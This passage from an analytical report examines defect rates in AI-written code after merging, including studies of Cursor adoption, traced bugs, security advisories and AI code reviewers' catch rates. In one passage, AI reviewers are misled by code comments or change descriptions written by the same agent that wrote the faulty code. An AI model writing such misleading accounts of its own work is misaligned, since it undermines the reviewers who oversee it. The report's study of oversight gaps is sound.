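These methods all act before the agent writes the feature, so they don't measure how many flaws a second AI system would catch afterwards. Veracode found that reasoning models averaged 56% and other models 51%, and suggests that the reasoning works like an internal code review. This gives only a rough hint of what a second system would catch, because a model checking its own work isn't an independent reviewer and the two groups of models differ in other ways.

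In Yang and colleagues' more encouraging test of AI reviewers, Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% of known bugs. If a reviewer caught the same share of the latent flaws in GPT-6 Astra's solutions, the number of insecure solutions per 100 tasks would fall from 48 to about 13. That is probably optimistic, because people had eventually noticed the bugs used in the test, and the reviewer may miss the same kinds of flaws as the agent.

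Working solutions look alike whether or not they are secure, so without a reliable automated check, someone has to read them all. In *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, Haynes (2026) estimates that Fable 5.1 produced secure solutions for about $10 each, 47% less than Opus 5, but that the same run required about $7,800 of human review.

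## Defects found after AI-assisted code is merged

Security benchmarks measure errors in code that nobody has checked yet, so researchers have to follow code after the merge to learn how many errors a real team misses. This is the most direct test of why corrections fall. If models have improved and people still catch the same share of errors, the number of missed errors per change should fall as fast as corrections do. If the only difference is that people check less, that number should rise.

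A team that counts both corrections and defects found after merging can work out the error rate and the catch rate, which it can't observe directly. Leaving aside needless corrections, the error rate is the two counts added together, per 100 changes, and the catch rate is the share of that total that was corrected before merging. Suppose corrections fall from 12 to 6 per 100 changes and defects found after merging fall from 8 to 5. The error rate has dropped from 20% to 11% and the catch rate from 60% to 55%, so better code explains nearly all of the fall in corrections.

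### Why the defects are hard to count

Users take time to find defects, so recent code tends to look cleaner than old code. Suppose every 100 changes contain 8 escaped defects, and users find half of the remaining ones every six months. They will have found 6 of the defects in code from a year ago, but only about 2 of those in code from three months ago. Comparing the two would suggest a large improvement when there was none. Researchers can avoid this by counting only the defects that users find within, say, 90 days of each merge, though that will leave out many that take longer to find.

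It is also often unclear whether an AI system wrote the code. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million code repositories for traces of agents. When they looked only for the account that Claude Code sometimes commits under, they found 28,154 commits. When they also searched commit messages for Claude's signature, they found 850,157, and they don't know how many other commits left no trace.

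Researchers who miss AI-written commits usually count them as human, which makes any difference in defect rates look smaller. Suppose agents write 300 of 1,000 commits, and 10% of the agents' commits and 5% of the human ones are faulty. If researchers recognise only 30 of the 300, the apparent human rate rises to 6.4%. The agents' defect rate then looks 1.6 times the human rate instead of double.

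To find out which change caused a bug, researchers usually look up the commit that last touched the lines later repaired and treat it as the cause. This can pick the wrong commit, for example when someone had only tidied up the line. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) calls such automatic tracing unreliable and notes that AI agents do it better but still make mistakes. Yang and colleagues used automatic tracing to build part of their test of AI reviewers. They kept the 1,168 most clearly traced pairs of bug and cause, and a Claude model then rejected 37% of them.

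A shift in the mix of work can change the defect rate on its own, just as it can change the correction rate. Khosravani and Mockus found that bug fixes made up 27% of the Devin pull requests they could classify, but 46% of the commits Devin made directly.

Developers and agents fix many errors before committing anything. *Between the Commits* (2026) points out that studies of committed code can't detect those errors. Researchers who have only the repository can therefore, at best, count the defects that escaped. To calculate a catch rate, they also need data from another source on the errors that were corrected.

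### Eight times the merges at half the defect rate

Suppose a team merges 100 changes a month, and 8 of them contain a defect found only after merging. With better agents, the team merges 800 changes a month, and 4% contain such a defect. The defect rate has halved, but the number of defective changes has risen from 8 to 32 a month.

The number of defects per change is the better measure of whether the code and the checking have improved, but users experience the total. If a team's output doubles, it has to halve its defects per change to keep the total from rising. At Spotify, monthly merged changes more than doubled, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), and the company responded by reviewing its testing, monitoring and ability to undo bad releases.

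Counting defects per finished feature can lead to a third answer, because AI has increased the amount of code more than the amount of useful software. Chen and Stratton found that firms produced 23% more pull requests after adopting agents, but their estimates rule out a rise of more than 12% in completed tasks. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in overall app use. If the team's 800 changes deliver only twice as many features as its 100 did, defects per feature have doubled.

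### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) is the study with the strongest design. It followed 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, the AI code editor, and 1,380 similar projects that didn't, from January 2024 to August 2025. For each adopter, it estimated how the project would have developed without Cursor and compared that with what happened, so a trend that affected all projects, such as a general slowdown, can't account for the difference.

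Projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as much code as expected in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months. The harm to quality lasted longer. Warnings from SonarQube, a program that flags likely faults and hard-to-maintain code, rose by 30%, and code complexity, which measures how hard the code is to follow, rose by 42%. Both increases were larger in projects where Cursor users wrote at least 80% of the commits, which makes it more likely that Cursor caused them.

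Most of the extra warnings came from having more code. When He and colleagues held the size of the codebase constant, adopting Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings, though complexity was still about 9% higher. The adopters therefore had more warnings in total, but not clearly more per line.

Warnings also seem to slow later work. By the study's estimates, a project whose warnings double adds about a third less code the next month. (The paper gives 50%, but its coefficient implies 33%.) This slowdown, if real, adds to the time lost repairing missed faults.

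Some warnings are false alarms, and many concern code that works, so a warning is not the same as an escaped defect. He et al. also didn't measure how often anyone corrected Cursor, so their results can't show whether people were checking less. Developers could choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all from August 2025 or earlier.

### Following AI-written commits forward

For *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 302,579 commits marked as coming from one of five AI assistants. They ran code scanners on each project before and after every commit, then checked whether each new issue was still in the latest version. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue. Nearly nine in ten issues were code smells, which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it.

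Some defects were more serious. In a Microsoft project, Copilot wrote code that built a database query from a table name the user could supply, the same kind of flaw as in the earlier Python example. The flaw stayed in the code for several weeks before the maintainer rewrote that part.

Liu and colleagues grouped the commits by age, which allows a rough check on whether newer agents leave fewer issues behind.

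| Age of the commits | AI-written commits | Issues introduced per commit | Issues still present |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 9 months | 17,612 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 6 to 9 months | 56,955 | 1.6 | 19% |
| 3 to 6 months | 79,986 | 1.4 | 28% |
| Less than 3 months | 147,979 | 1.6 | 21% |

Models improved a great deal over this period, which ended in early 2026, but the newest commits introduced about a third more issues on average than the oldest. This doesn't fit well with the idea that agents' committed code was getting much cleaner. But it's weak evidence that the code got worse, because more than 90% of the commits introduced no issues and the rest averaged 17 each, so a few huge commits could account for the difference. Claude's commits also had more issues on average than Copilot's, so a shift towards Claude would raise the average even if neither tool had changed.

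The share of issues still present hardly depends on their age. One possible reason is that developers remove most issues within weeks and rarely return to the rest. But Liu and colleagues searched every branch of each project, including unmerged work. Some issues may have disappeared because a reviewer caught them before the code was merged, which would make them corrections rather than escaped defects.

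AI-written commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed. The study didn't compare these with human-written commits, so it can't show whether people would have done better. The scanners were wrong about roughly one in seven issues in a sample that the researchers checked by hand.

### Tracing bugs back to their source

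Khosravani and Mockus compared agents with people, and the agents did better on two measures. For each bug fix by a person, they checked who had made the previous change to the same file. If agents caused bugs as often as people, the AI-written share of these previous changes should be about the same as the AI-written share of all commits. For Claude Code, it was only a third of that expected share, compared with 38% for the agent OpenHands and 56% for Aider, another coding assistant. Developers also undid 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of human commits in the same projects.

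The researchers see this as evidence against the idea that AI commits systematically introduce more defects. But they counted only fixes made by people, which leaves out any bugs that Claude introduced and then fixed at a developer's request. About 55% of Claude Code's commits mention fixing a bug. Including fixes from before a project adopted its agent would also make agents look better, because those fixes can't follow an AI-written commit.

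Khosravani and Mockus checked their method against a more precise one on 357 cases, and the two agreed 99% of the time on whether an AI system or a person was responsible. This agreement offers limited reassurance because the more precise method attributed only about 1% of the cases to an AI system. A method that attributed every case to a person would have agreed just as often.

Like a low correction rate, the low rate of undone commits could mean either few mistakes or little checking, because developers undo only the mistakes they notice. Developers undid OpenHands' commits more often than human ones (1.4% compared with 1.0%). OpenHands' commits could be worse than Claude Code's, or developers could be checking them more closely. All these comparisons use commits up to late 2025.

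Security advisories, the public notices that announce vulnerabilities, are clearer evidence that a defect was missed before merging. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* scanned 46,831 advisories published between May 2025 and March 24, 2026 and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI-written code. It could trace only the roughly 11,000 advisories that came with a fix, and about 0.7% of those involved AI-written code. It can recognise only AI tools that sign their commits, so 78 is a minimum.

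Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports 6 vulnerabilities in AI-generated code in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. But the amount of AI-written code was also growing fast. Khosravani and Mockus found that in projects that used agents, the AI-written share of commits rose from 1.6% in December to 6.7% in March. The number of vulnerabilities could therefore have risen steeply even if each change was as safe as before.

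People who merge without comment don't seem to filter out vulnerabilities. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined AI agents' pull requests that developers had accepted or rejected without discussion. Adding or removing a vulnerability made no difference to whether a pull request was accepted. This finding rests on relatively few cases, because more than 98% of the pull requests left the number of vulnerabilities unchanged, but it is what we would expect if reviewers rarely notice hidden flaws.

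### Less stable releases in 2025, better builds in 2026

DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, ran a global survey in June and July 2025 that asked how often new releases go wrong. People who used AI more also reported less stable delivery, meaning more releases that fail or need unplanned repairs (Google Cloud, 2025). DORA's explanation is that a larger volume of changes causes instability where teams lack strong automated tests and quick feedback.

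The same people reported higher code quality, according to findings that the analyst firm RedMonk quotes from the report. Both could be true if each change was better but teams released many more changes. Heavy users might also overrate their code, as participants did in Perry and colleagues' trial. The survey measured opinions at one point in time, so it can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. In Google's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), 30% of respondents said they had little or no trust in AI-written code, so uncritical trust is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

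Harvey of DORA told TechTarget that he wasn't surprised to see speed improve before stability. More recent figures suggest that stability may now be catching up. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) covers 22 million automated test runs from August 2026, using data from CircleCI, which sells the service that runs the tests. After a five-year low, tests now succeed more often on the main branch, the shared code that receives merged changes. Developers also repair a broken main branch sooner.

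Failures on the main branch are a reasonable measure of escaped defects because each one means an error got past the checks before the merge. This measure also covers much newer models than the other studies do, but it includes only errors that the tests can detect, which excludes most latent flaws. CircleCI also found that teams run more validation than before, so the recovery could come from better automated checks as well as better code.

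### Figures from companies that sell tools

CodeRabbit compared 470 pull requests and found about 1.7 times as many issues in the AI-written ones as in the human-written ones. The company sells an AI code reviewer, so it benefits if customers believe AI-written code needs more review. Its figure also covers issues in pull requests, which reviewers can still catch before the merge. If human-written changes contain 10 errors and reviewers catch half of them, 5 escape. If AI-written changes contain 17, reviewers would have to catch about 71% of them for the same number to escape.

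Faros, which sells software for measuring and managing AI coding, analysed data from over 10,000 developers in July 2025. According to its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, developers who used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, but their companies delivered no faster overall. Modus Create, a consultancy, reports from the same research that bugs per developer rose by 9%. Assuming that all three figures are per developer, bugs fell per task and per merged pull request.

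| Measure | Change with heavy AI use |
|---|---|
| Bugs per developer | up 9% |
| Bugs per completed task | down 10% |
| Bugs per merged pull request | down 45% |

The 45% drop may not mean the code got better, because developers may have split the same work into more pull requests. Bugs per task is probably the fairest of the three measures, and it fell only slightly. Pull requests also took 91% longer to review, which doesn't suggest that these teams were approving changes without checking them, although some of that time may have been spent waiting.

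GitClear, which sells code analytics, measures churn, the share of new lines that developers change or delete within two weeks. Using data up to 2023, it projected that churn would double between 2021 and 2024 and blamed AI assistants. In a study by He and colleagues, most of the extra warnings came from extra code, so they consider such accounts too simple. Churn is also hard to interpret because it rises both when code gets worse and when people notice and fix faults sooner.

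Jellyfish, another analytics company, supplied the data for Chen and Stratton's study and was more favorable. It wrote that code quality didn't seem to suffer in an early version of the study, which covered 500 companies. The later version found extra revisions at review, which could mean either that the code got worse or that reviewers were catching more of its faults.

### When machines do the checking

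Human corrections can also fall because machines have taken over the checking. In a LeadDev survey of 377 people, sponsored by CodeRabbit, 47% said that agents review their own code. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human-written ones. In a survey by the testing company TestMu, 81% of teams said they had merged AI-written code they didn't fully understand. That includes teams that did so only once, and developers don't always fully understand their colleagues' code either. Still, the surveys suggest that many teams no longer rely on a person reading and understanding every change.

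A team can't tell from escaped defects alone whether people correct less because the model improved or because a good automated reviewer catches errors first, since either can lower both human corrections and escaped defects. The team also has to record what the reviewer finds. In the earlier example, people correct 12 of 20 wrong changes and miss 8. If an automated reviewer removes 60% of the errors first and people stop checking, corrections fall to zero and 8 errors escape, as many as before the team had the reviewer.

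Jellyfish reports that its own developers who used the AI reviewer Bugbot received 39% fewer requests for changes and had 20% fewer bugs each, while producing about twice as many pull requests. That would be about 60% fewer bugs per pull request. The developers seem to have chosen whether to use Bugbot, and Jellyfish concedes that this may explain part of the difference.

The best available evidence on which bugs AI reviewers miss comes from Yang and colleagues' October 2026 benchmark. Without being told there was anything to find, Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that the original reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Even the lower figure is nearly twice Anthropic's estimate for its own reviewer on bugs behind past incidents.

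The AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on those that mixed code, tests and configuration. They also did worse on changes meant to fix a bug, perhaps because they mainly checked whether the fix worked and missed what else it broke. The odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the diff. A reviewer that finds 60% of the bugs not visible in the diff would therefore find about 80% of the visible ones.

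At the large company whose private code the researchers also tested, 23% of the bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. This difference accounted for about a fifth of the AI reviewers' worse performance on the company's code. Agents may also tend to write the kinds of changes that AI reviewers find hardest. In a small sample, Khosravani and Mockus found that OpenHands' commits added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for people's commits in the same projects.

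Some AI reviewers missed a bug because they relied on a misleading code comment or description of the change. This is especially concerning when the agent that wrote the faulty code also wrote the description. The reviewers mostly read and searched the code and seldom ran it. Opus 5, the best of them, ran code in fewer than 10% of its steps.

People and machines also tend to catch different bugs. The human reviewers were better than the machines at finding maintainability problems and worse at finding severe bugs. Teams that leave review to machines may therefore catch more of the bugs that cause failures but let in more of the complexity that He and colleagues found in projects using Cursor.

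Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs in the benchmark. If people stopped reading changes because Opus 5 had already reviewed them, the figure would drop to 71.9%, the share Opus 5 catches alone. Someone also has to read Opus 5's comments, about six per change, and the benchmark doesn't measure how many were false alarms.

Both percentages are probably higher than Opus 5 would achieve in ordinary work. It did worse on the bugs that the first reviewers had missed, so it would probably do even worse on bugs that nobody has noticed yet.
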